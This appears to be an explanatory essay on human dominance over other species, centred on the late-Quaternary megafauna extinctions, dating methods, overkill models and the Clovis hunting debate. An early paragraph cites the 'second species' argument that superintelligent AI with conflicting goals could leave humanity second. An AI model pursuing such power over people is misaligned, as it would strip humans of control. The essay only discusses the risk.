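# How cognitive advantage turned into human dominance over other species

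## What human dominance means and which large animals disappeared

Human dominance over other species is people's power to prevail in conflicts with other animals over land, food or survival. It is recent. For most of the past few million years, the human lineage was one group of medium-sized mammals among many larger ones, and elephants or their relatives lived in the Americas, Europe and northern Asia as well as in Africa and southern Asia. Most of the largest land animals disappeared over roughly the last 50,000 years, in what researchers call the late-Quaternary extinctions. Such large animals are usually called megafauna, which most studies define as species with an adult weight of 45 kg or more.

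The common explanation for human dominance is intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) noted that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and credited the human position to "cleverer brains". In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) wrote that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. It is less clear how intelligence produces this power. Gorillas are declining because of farms, mines, hunters and disease, and the people who run the farms and mines depend on tools and organisations that no single human mind invented. An intelligence gap in the strict sense is a difference in individuals' ability to solve problems and learn, apart from what others have taught them or equipped them with. How much of the gorillas' situation comes from such a gap is an open question.

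How humans came to dominate other species also matters outside biology because it is the basis of the "second species" argument, which Richard Ngo named in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If people build artificial agents that are much more intelligent than humans and whose goals conflict with human goals, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

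### Four things that dominance can mean

In everyday talk about dominance, people conflate four things: affecting another species, causing its extinction, winning a conflict with it, and controlling what happens to it. These require different abilities, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

Of the possible meanings of dominance, having an effect on other species requires the least. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, reconstructed the population histories of 139 living species of large mammal and found declines in 91% of them. The greater one-horned rhinoceros of southern Asia had one of the steepest. A statistical model that used only the arrival or spread of people in each region fitted these histories better than any model that included climate. If people did cause the declines,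 they had a large effect on the rhinoceros without wiping it out, and nobody alive at the time could have known. Large effects do not require much intelligence either. *Can trophic rewilding reduce the impact of fire* describes how the heaviest plant-eaters change whole landscapes by trampling and battering the vegetation.

Causing an extinction takes more force, but not necessarily more understanding. People brought the dingo, a dog, to Australia, and the thylacine (a marsupial predator), the Tasmanian devil and a flightless native-hen all vanished from the mainland at about the same time, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). All three survived on Tasmania, the thylacine until European colonisation. The timing does not prove that dingoes caused the losses. For the devil, one study catalogued in *The state of the late Quaternary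 megafauna extinction debate* (2025) leaves two main candidates: competition from dingoes, and a growing human population with new technology. Even if dingoes did eliminate these species from most of the continent, that would not mean that they controlled Australia or that the people who brought them had planned the result.

Elephants in China illustrate the third meaning, prevailing in a conflict. Over recent millennia the ranges of elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers there shrank severely, and Svenning and colleagues note that researchers widely accept the link with intensified human activity. Asian elephants still exist, but people won a long series of disputes with them over land. In most of these disputes, the people were farmers who wanted fields and had no policy on elephants.

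Control is a separate matter, and the best evidence for it is the recovery of some large animals. Since the early 1960s, the number of grey wolves in Europe has grown by more than 1,800% and the number of European bison by more than 16,000%. Svenning and colleagues attribute the expansion of Europe's large animals to greater tolerance in society. Europeans had the power to keep wolves away and to let them return. Some people now argue that there are too many large carnivores or deer and call for culls, a debate that is possible only because humans have some control over the outcome. That control is limited, however, and wild pigs have spread through much of the Americas, where they were introduced.

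Dominance is a species' power to prevail over others when they conflict over land, food or survival, whether or not it intends the result. Control is the power to deliberately steer what happens to another species, including the power to stop or reverse it. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, which is close to control because it refers to objectives. By that definition, hunters who wiped out an animal they relied on for food would have shown a lack of power, because they presumably wanted to keep eating. An extinction that people caused is therefore evidence of dominance, but whether it is also evidence of control depends on what those people wanted and what they could have prevented.

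### The people and the periods

A hominin is any member of the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage, which common estimates place six to seven million years ago. *Homo sapiens*, the only hominin alive today, appears in the African fossil record about 300,000 years ago. Other hominins also existed for most of the time since then. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and Denisovans, known mainly from DNA, lived further east. Small-bodied hominins lived on the islands of Flores in Indonesia and Luzon in the Philippines. Nearly all of these other hominins had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, during the same long period when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa and the large animals began to vanish.

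The extinctions are named after the Quaternary period, which geologists divide into two epochs. The Pleistocene ran from 2.58 million to 11,700 years ago and contained repeated ice ages. Its last part, the Late Pleistocene, began about 129,000 years ago. The Holocene, the present warm epoch, followed.

### Which animals disappeared, where and when

The losses were heaviest among the megaherbivores, plant-eating animals that weigh 1,000 kg or more as adults. Svenning and colleagues count 57 such species in the late Quaternary, of which 11 survive. The survivors are three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two species of wild cattle. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists ten of them as threatened. The 46 extinct species include 16 ground sloths, 12 relatives of the elephant, armoured glyptodonts the size of a small car,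 and *Diprotodon*, a giant marsupial related to wombats.

Below that weight, the share of species lost drops steeply. Excluding species found only on islands, the same review counts 40 extinctions among 48 mammal species of 1,000 kg and over (83%), 65 among 119 species between 100 and 500 kg (55%), and 31 among 98 species between 45 and 100 kg (32%). Among mammals lighter than 1 kg, 27 of 3,705 species died out, which is less than 1%. Plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates had almost no extinctions, apart from some species that depended on big animals, such as scavenging birds and large dung beetles. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* reports that heavier bird species were also more likely to die out, while brain size relative to body size made no significant difference.

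Losses varied greatly by region. Svenning and colleagues describe them as moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, more severe in northern Eurasia, worse again in the Americas and nearly total in Australia, where every land species of 50 kg or more disappeared. Counts of genera, which are groups of closely related species, show the same order. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) compiles those counts and estimates of when people arrived. The table lists both alongside the periods of loss, which for the four regions outside Africa come from Svenning and colleagues.

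| Region | Megafauna genera lost | Main period of loss (years ago) | Arrival of *Homo sapiens* (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 (21%) | Scattered; at least three in the Holocene | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 (35%) | 60,000 to 5,000, varying by area | 48,000 to 40,000 (Europe) |
| North America | 34 of 47 (72%) | From 20,000–15,000, with survivors until 7,000–5,000 | 20,000 to 12,000 |
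| South America | 50 of 60 (83%) | As in North America | 16,000 to 8,000 |
| Australia | 14 of 16 (88%) | 60,000 to 40,000 (with New Guinea) | 65,000 to 44,000 |

Counts of genera understate the losses, since a genus disappears from a continent only when its last species there does. The low figure for Africa also needs some care, because a count that starts 50,000 years ago misses an earlier decline in the continent's megaherbivores. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (2026) dates the start of that decline to about four million years ago, well before any hominin could hunt such animals. Africa then lost an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog in the late Quaternary.

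Large animals generally survived longer on islands. Svenning and colleagues date their extinction to about 13,000 years ago on the Channel Islands of California, 7,500 in Sardinia, 4,000 in the Antilles and 1,000 in Madagascar. In New Zealand the moas, giant flightless birds, died out about 600 years ago. The extinctions from Australia to New Zealand span more than 40,000 years. A single worldwide event, such as a comet impact, cannot account for dates so far apart.

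Most of the 134 extinct land mammals that weighed 100 kg or more lived in temperate or tropical places, though the best known are the woolly mammoth and the woolly rhinoceros. Many could live in a range of habitats and eat a range of foods. Any explanation has to account for the loss of forest and desert species as well as those of the cold northern plains, and for the survival of mice and frogs in the same places. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. A 2018 survey cited in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* found that ecologists tended to treat people as the main cause, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists largely regarded the matter as unresolved.

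### How researchers date a disappearance

Most of these dates come from radiocarbon dating. Plants take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, from the air, and animals take it in with their food. When an animal dies, it stops taking in carbon-14, and the amount in its body halves about every 5,730 years. Laboratories can work out how long ago the animal died by measuring how much remains in collagen, the main protein in bone. After 50,000 years only about 0.25% is left, and radiocarbon dating is reliable only up to roughly that age.

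Because so little of the original radiocarbon remains in very old bone, slight contamination causes large dating errors. A 50,000-year-old bone in which 1% of the carbon is modern will appear to be about 36,000 years old. Such contamination makes species seem to have lasted longer than they did, and laboratories now filter the collagen to remove it, as *Micro Methods for Megafauna* explains. The problem is worst for Australia, where the extinctions fall near or beyond the limit of radiocarbon dating. Researchers there also use luminescence, which measures how long ago grains of sand last saw daylight, and chemical changes in the eggshells of an extinct giant bird. Even so, the Australian dates deserve less confidence than the American ones, and *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* stresses how few reliably dated fossil sites Australia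 and New Guinea have for the critical period.

Fungal spores provide evidence of the decline in large animals that does not depend on bones. *Sporormiella* and similar fungi produce spores only on the dung of plant-eating animals, and the spores settle in lakes and seas along with pollen, with more spores where large animals are plentiful. In a core of mud from the sea floor off south-western Australia, spores fell from 9.7% before 45,000 years ago to 2% by 43,100 years ago, according to *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*. Svenning and colleagues report a similar fall at several North American sites about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago.

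Spores, however, track the total amount of dung and cannot identify the species that produced it. They can also show a population's collapse long before the date of its last fossil. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) describes how one team used spores to date the collapse of the island's large animals to early in the first millennium CE, and the youngest fossils to date their extinction to near the end of that millennium. The two dates are compatible because a population can crash centuries before its last member dies.

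DNA in sediment may also identify the species. Animals shed DNA in dung, hair and urine, and cold ground can preserve it for many thousands of years. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* reports mammoth and horse DNA from north-western Canada in layers about 9,200 years old, and perhaps as young as 5,700 years, much younger than the youngest dated bones. Another team found mammoth DNA in North American and Eurasian sediment 4,600 to 7,000 years younger than the youngest fossils and concluded that mammoths had survived on both continents well into the Holocene. Miller and Simpson (2022) objected in *When did mammoths go extinct?* that carcasses decompose so slowly in the Arctic that they could have kept releasing DNA for thousands of years. The team answered in *Reply to: When did mammoths go extinct?* that scavengers, sunlight and repeated freezing destroy most remains on the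 surface, and that mammoth remains would have been too thinly spread to matter much.

A later find strengthened the sceptics' case. Seeber, Batke and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes of Pleistocene megafauna retrieved from recent sediment layers*, took cores from two Siberian lakes, expecting to trace the mammals of the past few centuries. In one core, 22 of the 23 samples contained abundant mammoth DNA, and the richest came from a layer dated to 81 years ago, long after mammoths had died out. The DNA most likely came from old material that washed into the lake as permafrost thawed. A plant fragment more than 8,000 years old in the same core supports this explanation. The reply to Miller and Simpson dealt with remains lying on the surface, so it does not rule out contamination from thawed permafrost. Some of the late mammoth dates may still be right, but where frozen ground has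 thawed, DNA in sediment cannot establish them without other evidence.

The genomes of living animals also record past population sizes, and Bergman and colleagues used this record. A mammal has two copies of most of its genome, one from each parent. The more the two copies of a stretch differ, the longer ago their common ancestor lived. In a small population, that ancestor tends to be more recent. Researchers can therefore estimate how many animals were breeding in a given period from the share of the genome whose two copies have a common ancestor in that period. They use the species' mutation rate and generation time to convert the result into years. Across the 139 species, the fitted trend in population size falls by about 3% between one million and 50,000 years ago and by about 89% after that. These estimates are uncertain because a population that splits into groups that seldom interbreed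 can produce a similar signal, and errors in the assumed mutation rate shift all the dates for that species.

The last known fossil of a species is almost certainly older than its last living member, because few animals fossilise and researchers find and date only a fraction of those that do. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect. It is strongest for species that are rare as fossils, and Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, corrected for it by estimating how often each species appears in the fossil record. Archaeological dates for human arrival have the opposite bias, because the oldest known site is almost certainly younger than the first arrival of people.

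The two errors together can reverse the apparent order of events. In *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, Surovell (2026) simulated a founding group of 100 people who enter a region 13,500 years ago and hunt a population of 100,000 large animals to extinction in 514 years. After thinning the records of bones and camps to mimic the natural loss of older deposits, Surovell drew 30 random dates from each. The youngest bone typically dated to 58 years before the true extinction, and the oldest camp to 486 years after the true arrival. In more than half of the runs, the animals appeared to have died out before people arrived. With 500 dates from each record, the error for the extinction fell below ten years, but the error for the arrival was still 179 years.

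Surovell's simulation assumes that hunting caused the extinction, so it cannot test whether it did. Its small error in dating the animals' extinction also depends on a sudden collapse. A species that dwindled over thousands of years could leave a much longer gap between its last fossil and its end. The simulation does show how to interpret dates that seem to place an extinction before human arrival. If the last mammoth bone in a valley is three centuries older than the first hearth, people may still have met the mammoths. A gap of several thousand years would be much harder to reconcile with an encounter, because at ordinary rates of growth a human population soon becomes too large for archaeologists to miss.

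## Overkill: how a small number of hunters can eliminate slow-breeding animals

Overkill is the hypothesis that people hunted large animals faster than the animals could reproduce. It was popular in western Europe in the 1860s, soon after researchers there had shown that people once lived alongside mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses. Grayson and Meltzer (2003) describe in *A requiem for North American overkill* how it later lost support as an explanation for that region, where the arrivals and disappearances of large mammals closely followed changes in climate. The modern hypothesis comes from Paul Martin, a geoscientist at the University of Arizona. Martin (1966) argued in *Africa and Pleistocene Overkill* that the timing and severity of the extinctions followed the spread of people. The losses were early and moderate in Africa, later and heavier in America, and last and heaviest in Madagascar.

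### From a wave of hunters to a slow decline

Martin developed the hypothesis for North America in a 1967 book chapter and a 1973 article in *Science*. In the later version, usually called "blitzkrieg", hunters enter the continent from the north-west, multiply quickly on plentiful meat and spread in a front, killing off the large animals as they go. The animals disappear from any one place within a few centuries of the hunters' arrival.

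Grayson and Meltzer find four premises in Martin's argument: that human settlement of islands led to extinctions there, that the Clovis people were the first to live in North America south of the ice sheets, that they hunted a wide variety of the animals that vanished, and that those animals all vanished at about the same time. The Clovis people made fluted stone points roughly 13,000 years ago.

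The premise about islands is sound, but it lends limited support to a claim about continents. Island populations are small and have no neighbours to replenish them. Settlers on islands also burned forests and brought rats and dogs, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from hunting. The premise that the Clovis people came first is wrong, because people were living at Monte Verde in southern Chile more than a thousand years before Clovis. When Grayson and Meltzer wrote, only 15 of the 35 lost North American genera were known to have survived past about 14,000 years ago. The other 20 may just lack late fossils, but until someone finds them, Martin's premise about timing is an assumption for more than half of the genera.

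If the fast version is right, the losses should run from north to south. Surovell's team at the University of Wyoming tested this with radiocarbon dates. According to Popular Archaeology's *Research backs human role in extinction of mammoths, other mammals*, the declines began 15,000 to 13,300 years ago around Alaska, 13,200 to 12,900 years ago in the rest of the United States, and 13,900 to 12,600 years ago in South America. Alaska comes first, but the South American range contains the entire range for the rest of the United States, so these dates cannot show which of the two came next.

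Over larger areas, the fast version does not fit the evidence. Svenning and colleagues hold people responsible for the extinctions but call this version "clearly not adequate", because many declines and extinctions took thousands of years. In South America, people and the animals they hunted overlapped for about 10,000 years. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* distinguishes two other versions of overkill. In one, hunting caused the extinctions gradually, over millennia. In the other, nicknamed "sitzkrieg", fire, broken-up habitat and disease added to the effect of hunting.

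Martin had argued that archaeologists find so few sites where people killed these animals because the killing was over too quickly to leave many. If the killing went on for thousands of years, that explanation is much weaker, and defenders of a slow overkill need another reason for the shortage.

### Why a small extra loss is enough

Large animals mature late and have few young. An elephant is pregnant for about 22 months, usually with a single calf, and then takes several years to raise it. If half of a herd is female, half of those females are old enough to breed, and each breeding female has a calf every four years, births add about 6% to the herd each year, and ordinary deaths reduce that gain. A deer can breed at one or two years old and often has twins, so a herd of deer can grow several times as fast. Our World in Data notes that slow reproduction puts large mammals at greater risk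 from any cause, because their populations take longer to recover from a crash.

Slow breeding works well as long as adults live a long time. Svenning and colleagues think many of the extinct megaherbivores had no predators once fully grown, although their size did not protect them from projectiles, traps and fire. If so, human hunters began to kill adults, which had rarely died before old age and on which the population depended.

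A standard equation from ecology makes the argument exact:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

Here N is the number of animals alive, t is time in years, and dN/dt is the rate at which the population changes. The maximum growth rate, r, is how fast the population can grow when food and space are plentiful. The carrying capacity, K, is the number of animals the land can support, and H is the number that hunters kill each year. The term in brackets reduces growth as the land fills up. When N is tiny, the population grows at nearly the full rate r, and when N equals K, births only balance natural deaths.

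The population adds the most animals per year at half its carrying capacity, because a smaller population has fewer parents and a larger one has less food per animal. Putting N = K/2 into the growth term gives r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. This is the most animals hunters can take every year without eventually eliminating the population.

Suppose a region can support 100,000 animals of a hypothetical large species with a maximum growth rate, r, of 0.05, or 5% a year. Hunters can sustainably kill at most 0.05 × 100,000 / 4, or 1,250 animals a year. If they kill 2,000 a year, starting from a full population, the last animal dies after about 94 years. For a hypothetical deer-like species with an r of 0.4 and the same carrying capacity, the limit is 10,000 a year. If hunters kill 2,000 of these a year, the population settles at about 94,700.

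Killing 2,000 animals a year does not take many people. In a region with 100,000 large animals, 10,000 people living in bands of 25 could do it if each band killed five animals a year, or about one every ten weeks.

Hunting below the limit can still wipe out a population. If hunters kill 1,000 of the slow breeders a year, the population settles at about 72,000. But if a drought or an epidemic cuts it below about 28,000, births no longer make up for the killing, and continuing to kill 1,000 a year will drive it to extinction.

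### Fixed takes and fixed fractions

A fixed take assumes that hunters kill as many animals when the species is rare as when it is common. This is a strong assumption, because in the last year of the example they have to find and kill nearly every animal left in the region. A predator that ate only this species would go hungry long before then, so its numbers would fall and the surviving prey could recover. This is a common objection to overkill, and it has force where the hunters specialised in mammoths.

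This objection is much weaker for hunters with a varied diet. People who live mostly on deer, fish and plants do not starve when mammoths become scarce. The common foods sustain their numbers, so they can go on killing a mammoth whenever they meet one. Evidence that early Americans ate many kinds of food therefore counts against the claim that they specialised in mammoths, but not against the idea that a small number of hunters could eliminate a slow-breeding species.

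Hunters who kill what they happen to meet take fewer animals as a species becomes rarer, so a better model of their harvest is H = hN, where h is the share of the population killed each year. The population then settles at K(1 − h/r) if h is smaller than r, and dies out if h exceeds r, however large it was at the start.

The table applies both kinds of hunting to the two illustrative species, starting from 100,000 animals each.

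| Killed each year | Slow breeder (r = 0.05) | Deer-like species (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | Settles at about 72,000 | Settles at about 97,000 |
| 2,000 animals | Gone in about 94 years | Settles at about 95,000 |
| 2% of the population | Settles at 60,000 | Settles at 95,000 |
| 6% of the population | Gone in about 970 years | Settles at 85,000 |

In a full population of 100,000 animals, killing 2,000 is the same as killing 2%. But killing 2,000 every year empties the land in a century, while killing 2% every year leaves 60,000 animals alive. Whether a given amount of hunting causes extinction therefore depends heavily on what hunters do when the animals become hard to find, and we can learn little about that from bones and spear points. The rule about r is more robust, because under either kind of hunting, a level of killing that barely affects the deer endangers the slow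 breeder. Hunters with no preference for big animals would therefore still tend to eliminate them.

The fixed-fraction rule also shows how overkill could take thousands of years. If the number of people in a region grows slowly and their weapons improve, h rises gradually. A species with an r of 0.05 first becomes scarcer and disappears only after h passes 5%, while faster breeders decline later or survive. Svenning and colleagues expect drawn-out extinctions for this reason. But slow overkill is harder to test, because a long overlap between people and their prey would contradict blitzkrieg, whereas slow overkill is compatible with an overlap of almost any length. Testing it requires independent evidence of how many people there were and what they hunted.

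### Alroy's simulation

In 2001, the palaeobiologist John Alroy published the best-known attempt to simulate this process with realistic numbers. The simulation follows people and 41 species of large plant-eating mammal in North America, 30 of which are now extinct. It begins 14,000 years ago with a small group of people, who spread across the continent. Each prey species has its own range and growth rate and competes with the others for food, and the number of people depends on what they can catch. Alroy assumed that hunters killed animals at random, without seeking out the largest, and put only limited effort into hunting. He took the other inputs from published measurements where possible.

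The simulation correctly predicted whether a species died out or survived in 32 of the 41 cases. It also came close to the observed values for human population density, the amount of game people ate and how long people and the extinct species coexisted. The results held when Alroy varied the inputs that published data did not settle. According to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*, Alroy concluded that extinction had been unavoidable once people arrived.

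The simulation correctly predicted whether a species survived or died out in 32 of 41 cases. This is only slightly better than guessing that all 41 died out, which would have been right for the 30 that did. The stronger result is that modest hunting by a plausible number of people was enough to cause losses on the observed scale, even without climate change. This makes overkill a possible explanation but does not establish that it happened.

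Critics have mostly attacked the inputs, especially how fast the human population grows. They had made the same complaint about a 1975 simulation by Martin and the statistician James Mosimann. According to *New World Pleistocene Extinctions*, critics objected that the earlier model set human density, human population growth and the rate of killing too high, dated people's arrival too late, and relied on a single advancing front, which was too simple. In 1984, Whittington and Dyke built a new model without the front.

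Nielsen's *Computer simulations of the extinction of megafauna* is the harshest critique of Alroy's simulation. In Alroy's preferred run, the human population grows by 1.66% a year and doubles every 42 years. In the other runs, it grows by 1.14% to 1.92% a year. Nielsen estimates that the world's population was growing by only 0.0087% a year at the time, about 191 times more slowly than in the preferred run, and concludes that the simulation is worthless.

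This comparison mixes up two different rates. The world figure is an average over populations that had mostly filled the land they lived on, where births and deaths nearly cancelled out. An elephant population at its carrying capacity likewise does not grow, though its r may be 5%. The first people on an empty continent, however, had plenty of land and game. Nielsen suggests that a realistic model would start with no more than a few thousand people and a growth rate of about 0.01% a year. At that rate, 3,000 people would become about 3,300 after a thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with the spread of people across two continents. Alroy's rate is plausible for newcomers, but it is an important assumption, because nobody has measured how fast the first Americans multiplied.

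Nielsen also objects that the simulated animals hardly decline for the first 500 years and then collapse together, whether a species began with a thousand members or a million. Both features follow from the simulation's assumptions. At 1.66% growth a year, 100 people become about 6,000 after 250 years and nearly 400,000 after 500, if nothing slows them down. For most of that time, they kill far fewer animals than are born, but then kills exceed births within a few human generations. If hunters kill animals at random, they take a similar share of rare and common species, so a rare species need not die out much earlier.

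The archaeologists' objection is harder to answer because more computing cannot settle it. Grayson and Meltzer call the simulation sophisticated but point out that there is almost no physical evidence that people hunted most of the species in it.

### Animals that had never met people

Martin thought American animals were especially easy to kill because they had never met human hunters and did not recognise them as dangerous. Biologists call such prey naive. In the model, naivety raises the share of a population that each hunter can kill. With an r of 0.05 and 100,000 animals, 10,000 hunters cross the danger line if each kills slightly more than one animal every two years. If the animals do not flee and each hunter kills twice as many, 5,000 hunters are enough.

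The clearest evidence for naivety comes from islands. The dodo, a flightless bird from Mauritius, showed no fear of people, and many other island animals had lost the behaviour that protects their mainland relatives. Extinctions on the continents also fit this explanation. They were lightest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived with hominins for a very long time, and generally much heavier where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. Alroy suggested that moose, elk and bison survived in North America because they may have learned to avoid people, having evolved alongside them, including in Europe and Asia (Gallessich 2001, *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America*). These animals also had wide ranges and could move into Canada as the ice melted, which could explain their survival without learned avoidance.

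There are good reasons to doubt the overkill model. Unlike dodos, the large animals of North America lived with sabretooths and giant bears, and had defences against predators. Nagaoka, Rick and Wolverton (2018), in *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, point out that Martin therefore also had to assume that people were such efficient "superpredators" that those defences were useless against them. They write that other researchers often repeat this as fact, although nobody has shown that the hunters were that efficient or that the prey failed to respond.

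It is also unclear whether African animals had learned to fear people, since Africa's losses could have been lighter without any difference in fear. Svenning and colleagues note that animals under heavy human hunting today tend to become smaller and reproduce faster. Faster reproduction raises r, which would protect a species whether or not it feared people. Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable animals much earlier, so that hardier ones remained by 50,000 years ago. Or diseases that had evolved alongside hominins may have kept human numbers down there.

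Experience with people did not save every species either. Hunters were killing mammoths in northern Siberia 45,000 years ago, and mammoths later disappeared from there too, though wariness may have delayed their extinction. Fear leaves no trace in bones, so this is hard to test directly, and the evidence that prey on the continents were naive is mainly a geographical pattern with several other possible causes. Naive prey would have been easier to wipe out quickly, but overkill does not require them. Over a thousand years, even wary animals die out if hunters kill them slightly faster than they can breed.

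### What the hunters did not need to know

The equation has no term for the hunters' intentions, so they do not have to dislike mammoths, plan to get rid of them or understand how slowly they breed. Gallessich quotes Alroy as saying that the extinctions took so long that people "didn't realize it until it was too late". Svenning similarly told Nautilus magazine that events unfolded over such long periods and large areas that nobody had an overview, and that people had to survive as best they could.

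The hunters may have noticed more than that. In Alroy's preferred run, animal numbers hold steady for centuries and then fall steeply, so an old hunter near the end might well have remembered larger herds. But noticing would not have been enough to stop the decline. A band that spared the mammoths in its own valley would have left them for the next band to hunt. To keep the total kill below the limit, people would have needed to know roughly how many animals were left across the whole region and to have a way to make distant strangers hunt less.

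Overkill requires hunters who can kill healthy adults of species that other predators left alone, and who have enough other food to keep hunting after those species become rare. Humans needed skill to bring down a mammoth, but how much of that skill came from individual intelligence is a separate question.

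## Whether early people hunted the animals that vanished

In July 2026, two teams of archaeologists published nearly opposite views on whether the first widespread cultures of the Americas regularly hunted mammoths and the other giant animals that died out.

Archaeologists recognise these cultures mainly by their stone spear points. People across North America made Clovis points between about 13,400 and 12,800 years ago, striking flakes from the base to leave a groove, or flute, where the point joined the shaft. The name comes from Clovis, New Mexico, near the dry stream channel where an amateur archaeologist made a startling find in 1929, as Science News' *Clovis hunters' reputation as mammoth killers takes a hit* recounts. More than 10,000 Clovis points have since turned up, according to Kuta (2024), in *How Did Ice Age Humans Kill Huge Animals Like Mammoths?*

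Fishtail points, named for the shape of their base, are the earliest type to spread widely in South America and date from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago. Prates, Rivero and Perez (2022), in *Changes in projectile design and size of prey*, describe them as similar to Clovis points in age, shape and technique. They add that Fishtail points had been left out of the debate about extinctions because direct evidence that people used large animals in South America was so hard to find.

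### Mammoths and sloths at 50 sites

Ben Potter of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, James Chatters of McMaster University and six colleagues tested whether these people were specialists who lived off a few giant species or generalists who ate whatever each landscape offered. *Archaeologists tallied bones at 50 Ice Age sites across the Americas* (Dolan 2026) describes their method. The team included all 50 well-dated sites from the period where animal bones were clearly associated with human artefacts, and left out older sites with ambiguous signs of human activity. For each kind of plant-eating mammal, they counted the sites where it occurred and the smallest number of individuals that could account for the bones. They then multiplied that minimum number by the weight of meat and fat on one animal.

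University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* reports that, by that measure, animals over 1,000 kg supplied 83% to 88% of the food. The table gives the results by region and the team's dates for when the giants disappeared. Gomphotheres were relatives of the elephant.

| Culture | Years ago | Sites | Main sources of food, by edible weight | All megaherbivores | Giants gone by (years ago) |
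|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Beringian (Alaska and Yukon) | 14,000–13,300 | 8 | Woolly mammoth 82.6% | About 83% | 13,300 |
| Clovis (North America) | 13,400–12,800 | 25 | Columbian mammoth 73.1% | 87.9% | 12,800 |
| Fishtail (South America) | 12,900–11,600 | 17 | Gomphotheres 52.7%, ground sloths 28.1% | 87.5% | 11,600 |

Edible weight alone cannot show that people specialised. If a mammoth yields 2,000 kg of food and a rabbit 1 kg, mammoth makes up 91% of the edible weight at a camp with the remains of one mammoth and 200 rabbits, even though the people there caught rabbits far more often. The team therefore also compared the bones with estimates of how common each animal was nearby. Generalists who hunted whatever they came across should have left mostly the bones of common animals. Mammoths and ground sloths were rare, yet they dominate the sites, while rabbits and mice "barely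 register", in Potter's words.

Small bones also decay more easily than large ones, which could have skewed the result. When the team multiplied the counts of small animals by 100 to test this, mammals over 44 kg still supplied 98.3% of the edible weight at Clovis sites. In South America, where small and medium mammals made up 0.21% of the total, the same adjustment would leave the larger animals with about 83%. Kill sites could also skew the result, since they naturally contain the animal that died there, but large animals averaged 99.95% at the four Clovis camps away from any kill site.

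Multiplying the counts cannot correct for sites that nobody has found. Mammoth bones in a riverbank are easy to notice, but a camp where people spent a month eating rabbits, fish and roots may leave almost no trace. The sample could therefore over-represent mammoth eaters. Potter's main answer is that the toolkit includes large points and butchering tools but no fishing gear or tools for processing plants. This is good evidence against heavy use of seeds, because grinding stones last, but weaker evidence against trapping and fishing, because nets, snares and baskets rot.

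Specialisation would help explain how people spread across two continents in a few centuries. Mammoth hunters could use the same skills and tools from Alaska to Florida, while people who lived on local plants and small game would have needed generations to learn each new region. OPB's *Did the craving for mammoth kabobs drive early American migration?* (2026) quotes the team describing the hunters as "dietary specialists but habitat generalists".

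It also revives the objection that mammoth specialists would have gone hungry before they could kill the last mammoths. In The Debrief's *Major New Study Uncovers "Hemisphere-wide Evidence" Challenging Past Views*, Potter said the strategy favoured moving into areas with more large animals. After the largest animals had gone, the hunters' descendants lived on bison, fish, birds and plants, so the hunters could presumably have turned to bison while the last mammoths were disappearing.

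Potter considers the southward sequence of arrival, overlap and extinction strong circumstantial evidence that hunting was a major factor, compounded by climate change. But the sequence follows the spread of three cultures, not the first arrival of people, who had reached Chile before Clovis. The northern dates may also need revision if the mammoth DNA in younger Yukon sediment came from animals that were alive when the sediment was deposited.

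### The same traces from hunting and scavenging

Metin Eren, David Meltzer and three colleagues reviewed the 15 well-documented North American sites where Clovis points were found with the remains of mammoths, mastodons or gomphotheres. They think Clovis people probably both hunted and scavenged these animals. But they argue that archaeologists cannot tell which happened at any given site, according to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*.

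Different events can leave the same remains, a problem archaeologists call equifinality. Hunters who spear a mammoth and cut it up leave stone points among butchered bones, but so do people who find a mammoth already dead and use their points as knives. Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026) reports that the microscopic wear on Clovis points can come from hunting, butchery or dropping the point on the ground. Nobody has found a Clovis point, or a piece of one, embedded in a bone from any of these animals.

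Eren's team also argue that scavenging should be the default assumption, since nearly all meat-eating animals do it and many human groups did it in historical and recent times. It would be strange if Clovis people had ignored several tonnes of meat because they had not killed the animal themselves.

The evidence cited for hunting often fits scavenging too. At La Prele in Wyoming, people camped beside a mammoth. *The La Prele Mammoth Site* (Surovell 2023) describes several hearths, bone needles, a bead and the cooked remains of at least one other kind of large mammal. Surovell, who also worked on Potter's study, believes that hunters speared the mammoth and then set up camp to butcher it. He told LAist (*Humans may not have hunted woolly mammoths to extinction*) that he trusts the archaeology over Eren's earlier laboratory tests, in which Clovis points performed poorly against clay. But people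 who found a fresh carcass would have had the same reason to camp there.

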